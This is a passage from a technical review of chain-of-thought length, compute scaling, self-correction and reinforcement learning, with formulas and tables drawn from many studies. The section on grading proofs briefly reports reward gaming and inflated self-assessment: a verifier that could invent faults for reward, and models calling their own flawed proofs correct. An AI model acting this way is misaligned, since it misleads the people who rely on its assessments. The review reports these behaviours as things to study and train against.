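Nadgir, Balasubramanian and Chaudhari (2026), in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?*, offer an explanation. They treat a question as a choice among $N$ possible answers, and a chain of $n$ steps as a series of smaller choices with $m$ options each, so that $N = m^n$. They argue that the chance of a wrong choice grows with the number of options as $m^{2/d}$, where $d$ is the intrinsic dimension of the input, roughly the number of independent ways in which inputs vary. Adding up the steps, the error of the whole chain is at most proportional to

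$$n\,m^{2/d}$$

Take 10,000 possible answers and $d = 3$, the dimension in the paper's own illustration.

| Steps | Options per step | Relative bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 464 |
| 2 | 100 | 43 |
| 4 | 10 | 18.6 |
| 6 | 4.6 | 16.7 |
| 12 | 2.2 | 20.0 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few divisions. After six steps, the choices are already so easy that making them easier saves less than the extra steps add. The best number of options is $e^{d/2}$, about 4.5 here, whatever the size of the task.

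The inverted U in this theory depends on the assumption that every step is a new decision and none goes back to fix an old one. The theory gives good reason to expect a peak, but it is a poor way to calculate where the peak falls, because the optimum is extremely sensitive to $d$. At a dimension of 20, the ideal step would choose among some 22,000 options, so almost any written reasoning would be too finely divided. Nadgir and colleagues estimate dimensions inside a language model, but the estimate depends on how much of the variation one counts.

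### Bigger models, equally long answers

Eliassi-Rad's September 2026 study separates the effects of size and length. It tested five models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, on four tasks: adding numbers, checking whether brackets are properly nested, finding the parity of a string, and looking up the item at a given position in a list. Each model attempted 100 problems of each size, up to 500 items.

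In the addition task, the scale $s$ in the formula $e^{-n/s}$ rose from about 26 for the smallest model to about 364 for the largest. Ignoring occasional failures on very short lists, this gives the smallest model a 2% chance of correctly adding 100 numbers and the largest a 76% chance. The scale grew in proportion to the number of parameters raised to the power 0.69. To handle lists twice as long with the same accuracy, a model in this family would need about 2.7 times the parameters and about 2.7 times the computation per token. The larger models' correct answers were about as long as the smaller models', so shorter chains would not offset the extra computation.

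Some of that length looks avoidable. When the list in the lookup task doubled, correct answers became 43% to 48% longer, although a program can find item 200 in a stored list with no more work than item 20. Training may not have rewarded brevity, according to the study.

The comparison may also miss reductions in length, because it measures length only on correct answers, and a small model's correct answers could come disproportionately from problems it happened to finish quickly. The largest model was built on Llama and the other four on Qwen, so the models differed in more than size.

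Newer models seem to use fewer tokens. In *how well does rl scale*, Ord notes that OpenAI's o3 needs about three times as many tokens as GPT-5 to reach the same scores, including on tests of software engineering and graduate-level science. AISI also found that newer models solved some tasks with fewer tokens. If chains of thought get shorter in newer models but not in larger ones, the savings probably come from training. Some tasks have a proven minimum number of written steps, which limits the savings, but models often write far more than that minimum.

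### Beyond the lengths used in training

Whether extra tokens help may depend on whether the model was trained with that many. Tillman uses the term "compute extrapolation" for gains from compute beyond the training level. Tillman sets that level at the amount per task below which 99% of the training compute was spent, so that a few unusually long training runs don't distort the comparison.

Two numbers then describe how well a model extrapolates. The ceiling is the multiple of the training level at which performance stops rising. The slope is the gain beyond the training level divided by the gain the earlier curve predicts, so a slope of 1 continues the curve, 0.5 means half the expected gain, and 0 is flat. *Reasoning Cache* (2026) uses a looser definition that counts any improvement from a budget above the training level, even a tiny gain that takes a hundred times the tokens.

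Tillman thinks the evidence is fairly good that o1 and DeepSeek-R1 had almost no ability to benefit from thinking longer than they had in training. Setlur and colleagues tested for this ability in open models from the same period, using token budgets 1.5 to 2 times their estimates of the training budgets. On the 2025 AIME, increasing the budget from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens brought virtually no gain.

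Experiments by Setlur and colleagues suggest that longer thinking helps more when a model is good at checking its answers. They trained a model with 3 billion parameters on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers into an equation that reaches a target. Checking an equation is much easier than finding one, and models trained to respond within about 500 to 1,000 tokens kept improving when allowed 8 to 16 times as many. The same base model was poor at checking long multiplications, and on that task 16 times the compute raised accuracy by at most two points. After the researchers trained it on multiplications that included checks of the intermediate results, it also kept improving on that task beyond the response length used in training.

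This is good evidence of causation because only the checking behavior changed, while the network and the task stayed the same, but it comes from small models on narrow tasks. When the group applied its method to general mathematics, a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with up to 16,000 tokens continued to improve up to 32,000. That is twice the training limit, far below the ceilings of a thousandfold or more that Tillman considers possible.

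AISI used much larger budgets in its tests. Raising the total from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks. Models solved around 8% of the institute's narrow cybersecurity tasks only with 10 million tokens or more. No model with less than 30 million tokens completed a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones, as one would expect if developers were learning to train models that keep improving with budgets beyond those used in training.

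Those results don't prove it. Developers keep the lengths of their training runs secret, so a model that improves up to 50 million tokens may have trained on tasks of that size. McFadyen and colleagues also counted everything the model read and wrote, not only its thinking. An agent reads its context again at each call, so a hundred calls with a context of 100,000 tokens use 10 million tokens, even if the model writes little. The models had tools for the software and mathematics tasks, the system summarised old text when the context filled up, and in some runs the model received feedback on whether each submission was correct. These curves therefore don't measure the effect of extending a single chain of thought.

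Results were less favourable without summaries. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* deliberately left out methods that compress the context, and the performance of its ten models levelled off as their single attempts grew longer. Even in AISI's set-up, every model stopped improving on medical conversations within the usual budget. AISI's explanation is that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak. This agrees with the Countdown experiment. The evidence for gains far beyond the training length is therefore strongest for checkable tasks and for systems that do more than generate a chain of thought, and is still limited for a chain of thought on its own.

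### A chain of 100,000 tokens

Longer chains also require more computation per token. A transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones, so a chain of $T$ tokens takes about $T^2/2$ comparisons in each attention head, or 50 million for 10,000 tokens and 5 billion for 100,000. The rest of the network does the same amount of computation for every token, however much text came before.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their models' dimensions, but Meta does for Llama-3.3-70B, which has 80 layers. Ignoring the prompt, longer thinking with that design uses roughly the following resources.

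| Length of the chain | Attention, in quadrillions of operations | Everything else, in quadrillions | Memory for earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 0.13 | 1.4 | 3.3 GB |
| 100,000 tokens | 13 | 14 | 33 GB |

A 100,000-token chain of thought takes about 18 times as much computation as a 10,000-token one. Attention is a small part of the computation at 10,000 tokens, but at 100,000 it takes about as much as the rest of the network combined.

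The memory holds two lists of numbers per layer for each earlier token, so the model does not have to compute them again. In this design, it takes up 328 kilobytes per token and grows in proportion to the chain's length. The parameters take up 140 GB, but all users of a server share them, whereas each chain needs its own memory. A server with eight 80 GB chips has about 500 GB left after loading the parameters, which is enough for about 150 chains of 10,000 tokens at once, or 15 chains of 100,000.

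Longer chains also take more time, because a model must finish each token before starting the next. At 100 tokens per second, the 100,000-token chain takes nearly 17 minutes, while ten chains of 10,000 tokens can run in parallel in under two. Together, the ten chains fill the same 33 GB of memory but require only a tenth of the attention computation.

Providers charge per token, so customers don't see the squared term directly. OpenAI bills reasoning tokens as output, according to Klu (2026), a vendor's glossary. At Claude Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million tokens, a chain of 100,000 tokens would cost $4, ten times as much as one of 10,000. The provider has to recover the disproportionate cost of long chains through the average price.

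Standard attention needs a lot of computation and memory for very long chains, which gives developers a reason to prefer shorter chains, summaries or parallel attempts where those work as well. This does not put a ceiling on reasoning. Many newer designs reduce both the computation and the memory by letting some layers attend only to recent text or by storing earlier tokens in compressed form.

### Larger tasks or dearer ones

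A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over every use of the model, but the cost of thinking recurs with each task. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord sees o1 as the start of a shift from spending on training to spending on thinking. Ord's later comparison of o3 with GPT-5 suggests that ten times as much reinforcement learning improves performance about as much as letting the model write three times as many tokens. On this view, much of the recent progress came from models writing more, which users have to pay for on every task. Such progress would slow as the cost of an AI's work approaches that of a person's.

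In Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, Ryan Greenblatt replies to Ord that the cost of running a model can rise in two ways. If a person costs $50 an hour and a model does a one-hour task for $2, the model costs 4% of the human price. If its successor does an eight-hour task for $16, it costs eight times as much because it does more work, but that is still 4% of the human price. If the successor instead needs $160 for the eight-hour task, it costs 40% of the human price, and further progress of the same kind will soon make the model more expensive than the person. Greenblatt uses the term "inference scaling" only for this second case.

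Greenblatt expects a given model's costs to rise in proportion to task length up to some point, after which returns fall off. In areas where answers are easy to check, doubling the task length might then take eight times the compute. Better models would mainly extend the range over which costs stay proportional. Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 was of this kind, with exceptions such as the gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which probably depended on using far more compute relative to human cost. The article's graphs use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but don't show which case is more common.

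AISI's measurements supply some of the missing evidence. The smallest number of tokens used in a successful run was roughly proportional to human working time, as Greenblatt's account requires. The proportion is loose, since AISI's round figures (thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week) grow faster than the time does.

Progress at a fixed token limit is stronger evidence against the idea that recent gains come mostly from higher spending. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the length of cybersecurity task that the best models complete 80% of the time has doubled about every 4.7 months since late 2024. Newer models may have used more of that limit, and their tokens may have cost more, so spending may still explain some of the growth.

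The longest tasks look more like Ord's case. For the best models in the study, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the horizon from about 2 hours to 14. The limit grew 20-fold and the horizon 7-fold, so the number of tokens allowed per hour of human work nearly tripled. AISI also found that measured progress over the past year was about 60% faster at the higher limit. The fastest estimates of progress therefore depend partly on runs in which the model gets more compute for each hour of work it replaces.

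If all 50 million tokens were output tokens at Claude Fable 5.2's price, one run would cost $2,000, more than many professionals earn in 14 hours. The actual cost would be much lower, since most of the tokens in such runs are probably input tokens, which are cheaper. AISI expects falling prices to make large budgets more accessible. Lower prices would delay the point at which the model costs as much as a person, even if the longest tasks keep needing more tokens per hour of work.

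## When self-reflection corrects mistakes

In the Countdown and multiplication experiments, longer thinking helped the models that could check their work. Self-reflection could therefore offset the errors that build up along a chain of thought, if it fixes more mistakes than it causes. Researchers use the term "self-reflection" for at least three procedures, and a result about one may not hold for another.

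| Procedure | What the model reads | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted review | the question, its finished answer and a request to look for mistakes | comments, then the same answer or a new one |
| Backtracking | the question and its own unfinished chain of thought | more of the chain, in which it may drop an earlier step |
| Trained checking pass | the question, a finished answer and often grading rules | a revised answer, or a list of faults and a score |

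Models backtrack without being prompted to. A trained checking pass looks much like a prompted review, but it comes from a model that developers have rewarded for judging or revising answers well.

### The arithmetic of a review

Suppose a model answers correctly with probability $a$. A review turns a wrong answer into a right one with probability $f$ and a right answer into a wrong one with probability $b$. Accuracy after the review is

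$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f$$

If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, a review with $f = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$ fixes 4 of the 20 wrong answers but makes 8 of the 80 right ones wrong, so accuracy falls to 76%. With $f = 0.3$ and $b = 0.02$, the review fixes 6 answers and makes 1.6 wrong on average, so accuracy rises to 84.4%.

A good model has many right answers to lose and few wrong ones to fix, so it can't afford to spoil many. A review raises accuracy only if $a$ is below

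$$\frac{f}{f+b}$$

and repeated reviews settle at this same level, because fixes and losses balance there. For $f = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$ the level is 67%, so each further review drags the model down from 80% towards it. For $f = 0.3$ and $b = 0.02$ it is 94%.

These long-run figures assume that $f$ and $b$ stay constant, which is doubtful. Reviews probably fix the easy mistakes first, so $f$ should fall from one round to the next. It may also fall as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) split self-correction into detecting, locating and correcting errors, and tested three models on school mathematics problems. According to the summary in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), the weaker models corrected a larger share of their own errors because the stronger models' errors were deeper.

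### Asked to look again

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again with the review in context. The models received no hint about whether the answer was right. On GSM8K, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. Llama-2's fell from 62.0% to 43.5% and then 36.5%. GPT-3.5 lost only about a point on GSM8K, but on a multiple-choice test of common sense it dropped from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

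Most of the models answered only 200 questions per test, so each question counts for half a percentage point. GPT-4-Turbo scored 91.5% before review and between 88% and 91% after it. Those losses could be noise, but Llama-2's were too large to be explained that way.

Earlier papers had reported gains from the same kind of review. Huang and colleagues found that some of those experiments had used the correct answers to decide when to stop reviewing, so the model could not change a right answer to a wrong one. This sets $b$ to zero in the formula, so accuracy cannot fall. GPT-4 reached 97.5% under this stopping rule. Another reported gain came from a poor initial prompt. The task was to write text using a given list of concepts. Clearer initial instructions raised the score to 81.8 without any review, and adding review then lowered it to 75.1.

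Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, measured how well GPT-4 checks its own solutions. The model proposed a solution, judged it in a separate request, and tried again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. The problems were the Game of 24 (combining four numbers to make 24), graph colouring, Blocks World, and a version of Blocks World with disguised vocabulary. For comparison, a reliable program judged the solutions instead of GPT-4.

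| Puzzle | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | A program checks | Correct solutions GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 21% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 96% |
| Blocks World | 40% | 55% | 60% | 15% |
| Disguised Blocks World | 4% | 0% | 10% | 97% |

(The program's column is for feedback that said only whether the solution was right.)

Graph colouring means colouring a set of points so that no two connected points have the same colour. Checking a solution only requires looking at each connection once, yet GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. Its verdicts were right 72.4% of the time, less often than if it had rejected every colouring (76.4%). GPT-4 checked solutions much better in ordinary Blocks World, and self-review helped there. The disguised version of Blocks World has the same logic, so GPT-4's ability to check must have depended on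 familiar wording.

These models predate reasoning models. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) tested prompted reviews on two much larger models, Hy3 and Nemotron. Hy3 scored eight points higher on GSM8K after a review, but did not change the substance of any answer that the study could compare. The gain came from repairing answers in an unusable format, probably because many first attempts had run out of tokens before stating a result. In two of the five tests, Nemotron changed the substance of 2.5% to 2.7% of its answers, and the helpful and harmful changes cancelled out. The paper calls this evidence exploratory, but it suggests that these models fail differently from GPT-4, rarely spoiling right answers or fixing wrong ones.

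*LUCID* (2026) reports a gain on a different task, judging whether individual steps of reasoning are sound. One review raised accuracy on 1,000 steps from 79.0% to 85.7%, and three repeat runs gave similar results. The whole improvement came from withdrawing false alarms, which fell from 144 to 76. The model did not find more of the unsound steps, so this kind of review would help a checker that objects too often but not one that misses errors.

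### Errors a model would catch in someone else's work

A model may fail to correct a mistake because it lacks the necessary knowledge, or because it has the knowledge but doesn't use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these cases by placing the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own answer, which the model could then continue. When asked for 1 + 1, a model might stop after "The answer is 3" if those words were in its own answer, but would explain that the answer is 2 if the user had written them.

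Tsui defines the blind spot as

$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy with the error in the model's answer}}{\text{accuracy with the error in the user's message}}$$

so a model that recovers from 20% of its "own" errors and 60% of the user's has a blind spot of 67%. The average over 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. For Claude Sonnet 4, it was 41.4%.

The figure probably overstates the problem in ordinary use. Models normally stop writing after a finished answer but reply to a user's message, and the experiment can't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of whose error it is. When Tsui took mistakes that models had actually made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They could therefore have caught at least that share in their own work, but they may have been unable to catch most of the rest.

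Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. With thinking turned off, Qwen3-14B reached the right answer 11.7% of the time without "Wait" and 86.8% with it, slightly more than with thinking turned on. Every item in Tsui's benchmark contains an error, so it measures $f$ but not $b$. A model that reconsidered everything would do very well on it but might still make many correct answers wrong. This could explain the apparent conflict with the experiments in which "Wait" failed to keep improving reasoning models.

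Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, the failure to act on a visible mistake. Tsui attributes this to their training data, which contains many examples of errors followed by corrections, while ordinary instruction data contains almost none. Training Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 reasoning examples reduced its blind spot by 76%. In these small and medium-sized models, then, the blind spot comes from training rather than architecture.

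### Second thoughts inside a chain

Backtracking is harder to score because there is often no answer before and after it to compare. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, used another language model to find every possible final answer in a chain of thought. They counted everything after the first one as reflection. Eight reasoning models each produced 3,427 chains on five sets of mathematics problems.

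More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. Reflection took up 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised final accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Self-reflection rarely changes the answer, but a model that is usually right at first has few answers to correct. Qwen3-8B averaged 84.7% accuracy when allowed to finish reasoning. When Kang and colleagues stopped it at its first answer, it averaged 80.9% and used 30% fewer tokens. Continuing therefore removed about a fifth of the errors, which may justify the extra tokens on an important question. The method also counts any correction made before the first complete answer as ordinary reasoning rather than self-reflection, and some of the most useful backtracking may happen there.

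The training experiments are stronger evidence against the idea that models learn to correct themselves. In two models, reinforcement learning raised the accuracy of first answers by 4.6 and 7.7 points, while the contribution of later reflection grew by only 0.3 and 0.1. The group also trained ordinary models on worked solutions, varying the share in which a wrong answer was followed by a right one. Models trained with a larger share were no better at correcting wrong answers, although they learned by imitating finished text and not through reinforcement learning.

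d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for changes of strategy in more than a million chains from models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. These appeared in about 6.3% of chains, usually ones with lower accuracy. That alone doesn't show that the changes did harm, since a model is more likely to change course when it is already failing. The models were also weak. The main one rose from 31% to only 35% on MATH-500 over its training run.

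Their intervention is more useful. They measured entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many next tokens, and asked for a second attempt. For high-entropy answers, this raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 8.4 points. The formula shows why reviewing only uncertain answers can help. With $f = 0.2$ and $b = 0.1$, a review lowers an accuracy of 80% to 76% but raises an accuracy of 40% to 48%.

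*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes reactive correction, which follows a contradiction or a failed check, from proactive correction, where the model doubts a step before any error is visible. Reactive correction was more common, but nothing triggers it when a chain goes wrong without an obvious contradiction. Proactive correction was largely absent in ordinary models and appeared consistently in reasoning models. The study counted only chains that ended in the right answer, so it doesn't show how often such corrections work. Models stuck with early mistakes in Apple's puzzles, possibly because no contradiction appeared in time.

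### Where "wait" comes from

The sudden rise of "wait" in DeepSeek's training run suggested that reinforcement learning had taught the model to reflect. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that a group of reflective words became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, so the higher limit may account for part of the spike.

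*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) found that the base model DeepSeek started from already wrote "wait" and "Aha" in answers to mathematics questions. The trained model reflected more often, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate. Other papers also report traces of reflection before reinforcement learning. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) found spontaneous reflection in about 0.6% of a pretrained model's answers, and *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) found that OLMo-2 models pointed out errors more often as pretraining went on.

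In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked how often open models wrote "wait" at different stages of training. They examined 18 reinforcement learning runs that started from base models without the word. It stayed almost absent in 17 of them, although accuracy across the runs rose by a median of 42.9 points. One 32-billion-parameter model went from 10.8% to 91.4% on MATH-500 and wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. In OLMo-3, the word became about a hundred times as frequent during a late stage of pretraining whose data included reasoning traces. Reinforcement learning then more than doubled its frequency.

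On this evidence, reinforcement learning usually amplifies a way of writing that was already in the training data. The large gains without "wait" also show that a model can improve a lot without this kind of visible reflection. Some of those gains are less impressive than they look, since the 10.8% partly reflects a prompt that didn't suit the base model. A model can also recheck a calculation without writing that it is doing so.

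To test whether mistakes prompt words such as "wait" and "hmm", Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions with and without a planted arithmetic error. After reinforcement learning, these words distinguished the two cases better, but the model also wrote them more readily in general, and they were still an unreliable sign of an error.

### Training the review

If models change right answers to wrong ones because nobody trained them to review their work, training might reverse the result. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) first trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to imitate successful corrections. The model either kept changing right answers to wrong ones or learned to change almost nothing. Ordinary reinforcement learning on two attempts had a similar flaw, because a model can earn full reward by making its first attempt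 as good as possible and then repeating it.

Their method, SCoRe, has two stages. Training first improves the second attempt while holding the first close to what the original model would write, so that there are still mistakes to correct. It then rewards both attempts and adds a bonus proportional to

$$r_2 - r_1$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards for the two answers. Fixing a wrong answer earns the bonus, spoiling a right one incurs a penalty of the same size, and leaving correctness unchanged earns nothing extra.

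Kumar and colleagues report changed answers as shares of all problems, as does *Refining Over Resampling* (2026). Dividing the share that changed from wrong to right by the share initially wrong gives $f$, and dividing the share that changed from right to wrong by the share initially right gives $b$.

| Model and task | Before review | After review | $f$ | $b$ | Level for repeated reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
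| Gemini 1.5 Flash, mathematics | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 24% |
| The same with SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% | 86% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, programming | 53.7% | 56.7% | 17.1% | 9.1% | 65% |
| The same with SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 31.9% | 5.7% | 85% |

In mathematics, a review lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterward, an improvement of 15.6 points. Most of the improvement, 14.4 points, came from spoiling fewer right answers, and only 1.2 points came from fixing more wrong ones. In programming, the model also became much better at fixing mistakes.

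The trained review also made better use of compute than sampling more independent answers. With 32 responses per problem, majority voting over independent answers gained 7.4 points, while using half the responses for reviews before the vote gained 10.5. The levels in the last column are less certain, because Kumar and colleagues trained only one round of review and later rounds might behave differently.

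### Grading proofs

A model can reach the right final number through wrong reasoning, and a proof has no final number to check. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model asked to write and assess a proof in the same response tended to call it correct even when a separate verifier easily found flaws. They set out to train the model to assess itself honestly.

Mathematicians graded sample proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a verifier model learned to predict the grades and list the faults in each proof. The verifier could earn full reward by predicting the right grade even if it invented the faults. A second model was therefore used to check whether the listed faults existed, which raised the average quality score of the verifier's reports from 0.85 to 0.96.

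The proof writer then had to produce a proof and an assessment of it. If both are in the required format, the reward is

$$R = 0.76\,s + 0.24\,(1 - |s' - s|)\,m$$

where $s$ is the verifier's grade, $s'$ is the writer's own grade and $m$ is the quality of its assessment. A worthless proof that the writer calls perfect earns nothing. The same proof with an honest, accurate list of its faults earns 0.24, and a perfect proof that the writer recognises as perfect earns 1. Honesty pays, but less than solving the problem does.

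The trained model could then revise its own proofs, stopping when it found no more faults or reached eight attempts. Average quality rose substantially with the number of attempts allowed. The group's own verifier graded that test, so the model may have partly learned to write proofs that this verifier scores highly. The competition results are better evidence because human experts graded them. Generating many proofs in parallel and checking them repeatedly, the model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university competition where the best human score was 90.

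Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, got a similar Olympiad result without training a model. The same model wrote a solution, improved it, and then, under a different prompt, reported every error and gap. In an optional step, the model removed unfounded complaints from the report before revising its solution. The pipeline accepted a solution only after it passed five checks.

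The pipeline solved five of the six problems with each of Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5. The same models scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1% when each produced 32 solutions and picked the best. On a university competition that an outside group graded, the pipeline raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7% to 94.5%.

Besides adding checks, Huang and Yang's method gave Gemini more room to think. Gemini can spend at most 32,768 thinking tokens on one request and nearly always used them all on its first attempt, so each later request let it think further. Huang and Yang describe their checker as quite reliable but did not measure its error rates. Still, their results are hard to reconcile with the view that prompted review cannot work without training for it. GPT-4 had lost accuracy when it reviewed its answers to school problems, but two years later reasoning models with detailed instructions were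 using reviews to solve Olympiad problems.

If the five checks are independent, a flawed proof that passes each one 30% of the time passes all five about once in 400 attempts. A sound proof that passes each check 90% of the time passes all five only 59% of the time, but the system can revise it and try again. More checks won't help if the model misses a particular gap for the same reason every time, because the checks then aren't independent.

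### Is checking easier than solving?

Complexity theory gives a reason to expect checking a solution to be easier than finding one. For many problems, including graph colouring, no known method finds solutions quickly in every case, but a short program can check one quickly. This difference is in the number of steps a correct procedure needs. A model can still carry out those steps incorrectly, as GPT-4 did when it rejected valid colourings.

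The gap also varies greatly from task to task.

| Task | Finding an answer | Checking a proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown | search many combinations of numbers | work out one equation |
| Graph colouring | search many colourings | look at each connection once |
| Adding a long list | add every number | usually add them all again |
| Tower of Hanoi, full list of moves | write every move in order | follow every move in order |
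| A mathematical proof | find the idea and work out the steps | judge whether each step follows |

In Countdown and graph colouring, a model can save a great deal of work by guessing a solution and checking it. Adding a long list a second time saves no work, but it can reveal a random error if the two totals disagree.

The Tower of Hanoi is particularly poorly suited to self-checking. If DeepSeek-R1 made errors at its estimated rate of 0.67% per move while following a correct list of 255 moves, and each error led it to reject the list, it would reject 82% of correct solutions. A model could lower that rate by rechecking the move it flagged, much as Huang and Yang's pipeline reviews reported errors before acting on them. But a model simply told to check the whole list would be prone to the same errors as when writing it.

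Proofs are harder to check because a false step can look plausible and finding the flaw may take insight. Shao and colleagues found it easier to confirm a reported flaw than to find one from scratch, so they could eventually replace the human graders with repeated automatic checks. Less structured work may not offer this advantage. *Illusions of reflection* (2025) reports systematic failures when models reflected on an open-ended task.

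A model may find an error in its work and still be unable to fix it. On the competition problems that DeepSeekMath-V2 failed to solve, it typically identified the real faults in its own proofs. This contradicts the idea that a model that can't find the right step also can't recognise a wrong one. Self-reflection still let the model report that its proof was incomplete.

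## What reinforcement learning adds

Reinforcement learning can reward a good solution only after the model has written one. Researchers disagree about whether this training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. If it only improves reliability, more of it won't enable the model to solve problems beyond the base model's abilities.

### One round of training

In each round of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts every problem several times, and training makes the attempts that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. DeepSeek's formula gives rare successes the most weight. If 8 of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. If only one is right, it gets about +3.9 and the others get about −0.26. If none is right, the model learns nothing from the problem, because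 all wrong attempts score zero, including those that went wrong only in the last line.

A model that solves a problem with probability $p$ gets at least one success in 16 attempts with probability

$$1-(1-p)^{16}$$

That is 15% if $p$ is 1%, and 1.6% if $p$ is one in a thousand. If $p$ is one in a million, the first success takes about 60,000 groups on average.

The model may still learn to solve such a problem, because training on other problems changes the same parameters, but this doesn't always happen. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), models had to apply four functions in a row to a string of characters. Reinforcement learning without a warm-up stayed below 3% accuracy. A supervised warm-up on such compositions brought accuracy to about 40%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to about 50%. Together, these two stages used half as many training tokens as reinforcement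 learning alone. The network could evidently learn the task, but without the warm-up its own attempts gave it too little to learn from.

### Base models catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after this training. They drew $n$ answers per problem, counted the $c$ correct ones, and estimated pass@k as

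$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

which is one minus the chance that $k$ answers picked from the $n$ are all wrong. In mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, the trained models were ahead with one attempt. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

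For example, suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, it has a 90% chance of solving six of them and no chance of solving the other four.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 5 | 41% | 60% |
| 9 | 61% | 60% |
| 100 | 99.997% | 60% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve four problems that the base model can. The base model's advantage only helps someone who can pick out the right answer among many wrong ones.

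The effect was milder when Yue and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 olympiad-level problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
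| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

At 128 problems per step, the model went through its training set about 29 times. After step 150, its pass@1 rose by 16 points on those problems but by only three on new ones, so some of the later narrowing may come from training repeatedly on a small set. The narrowing also depends on the algorithm. Reinforce++, one of the six algorithms the group compared, ended less than a percentage point above the base model at 256 attempts on both sets.

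Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model limits what a model trained with reinforcement learning can do. On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. But a model of similar size trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought clearly outperformed its base model at every number of attempts. The limit therefore comes from training a model on its own attempts, not from the network itself.

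### Guesses and rare successes

Lucky guesses inflate pass@k, but they don't fully explain why the base model catches up with the trained one. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses, the most attempts that Yue and colleagues allowed, would include the right answer 64% of the time. They therefore read the reasoning on the hardest problems that the models had solved. On the AIME, after removing problems that the model could sometimes guess without reasoning, they found a sound chain for five of the base model's six clear cases and four of the trained model's six. The base model also caught up in programming, where a guess almost never passes the tests.

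In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt as successful only if both its reasoning and its answer were correct. By this measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. An 8-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning, and incomplete chains counted as incorrect. A base model would lose credit for skipping steps it could have written out, so part of the trained model's lead may come from writing out more steps.

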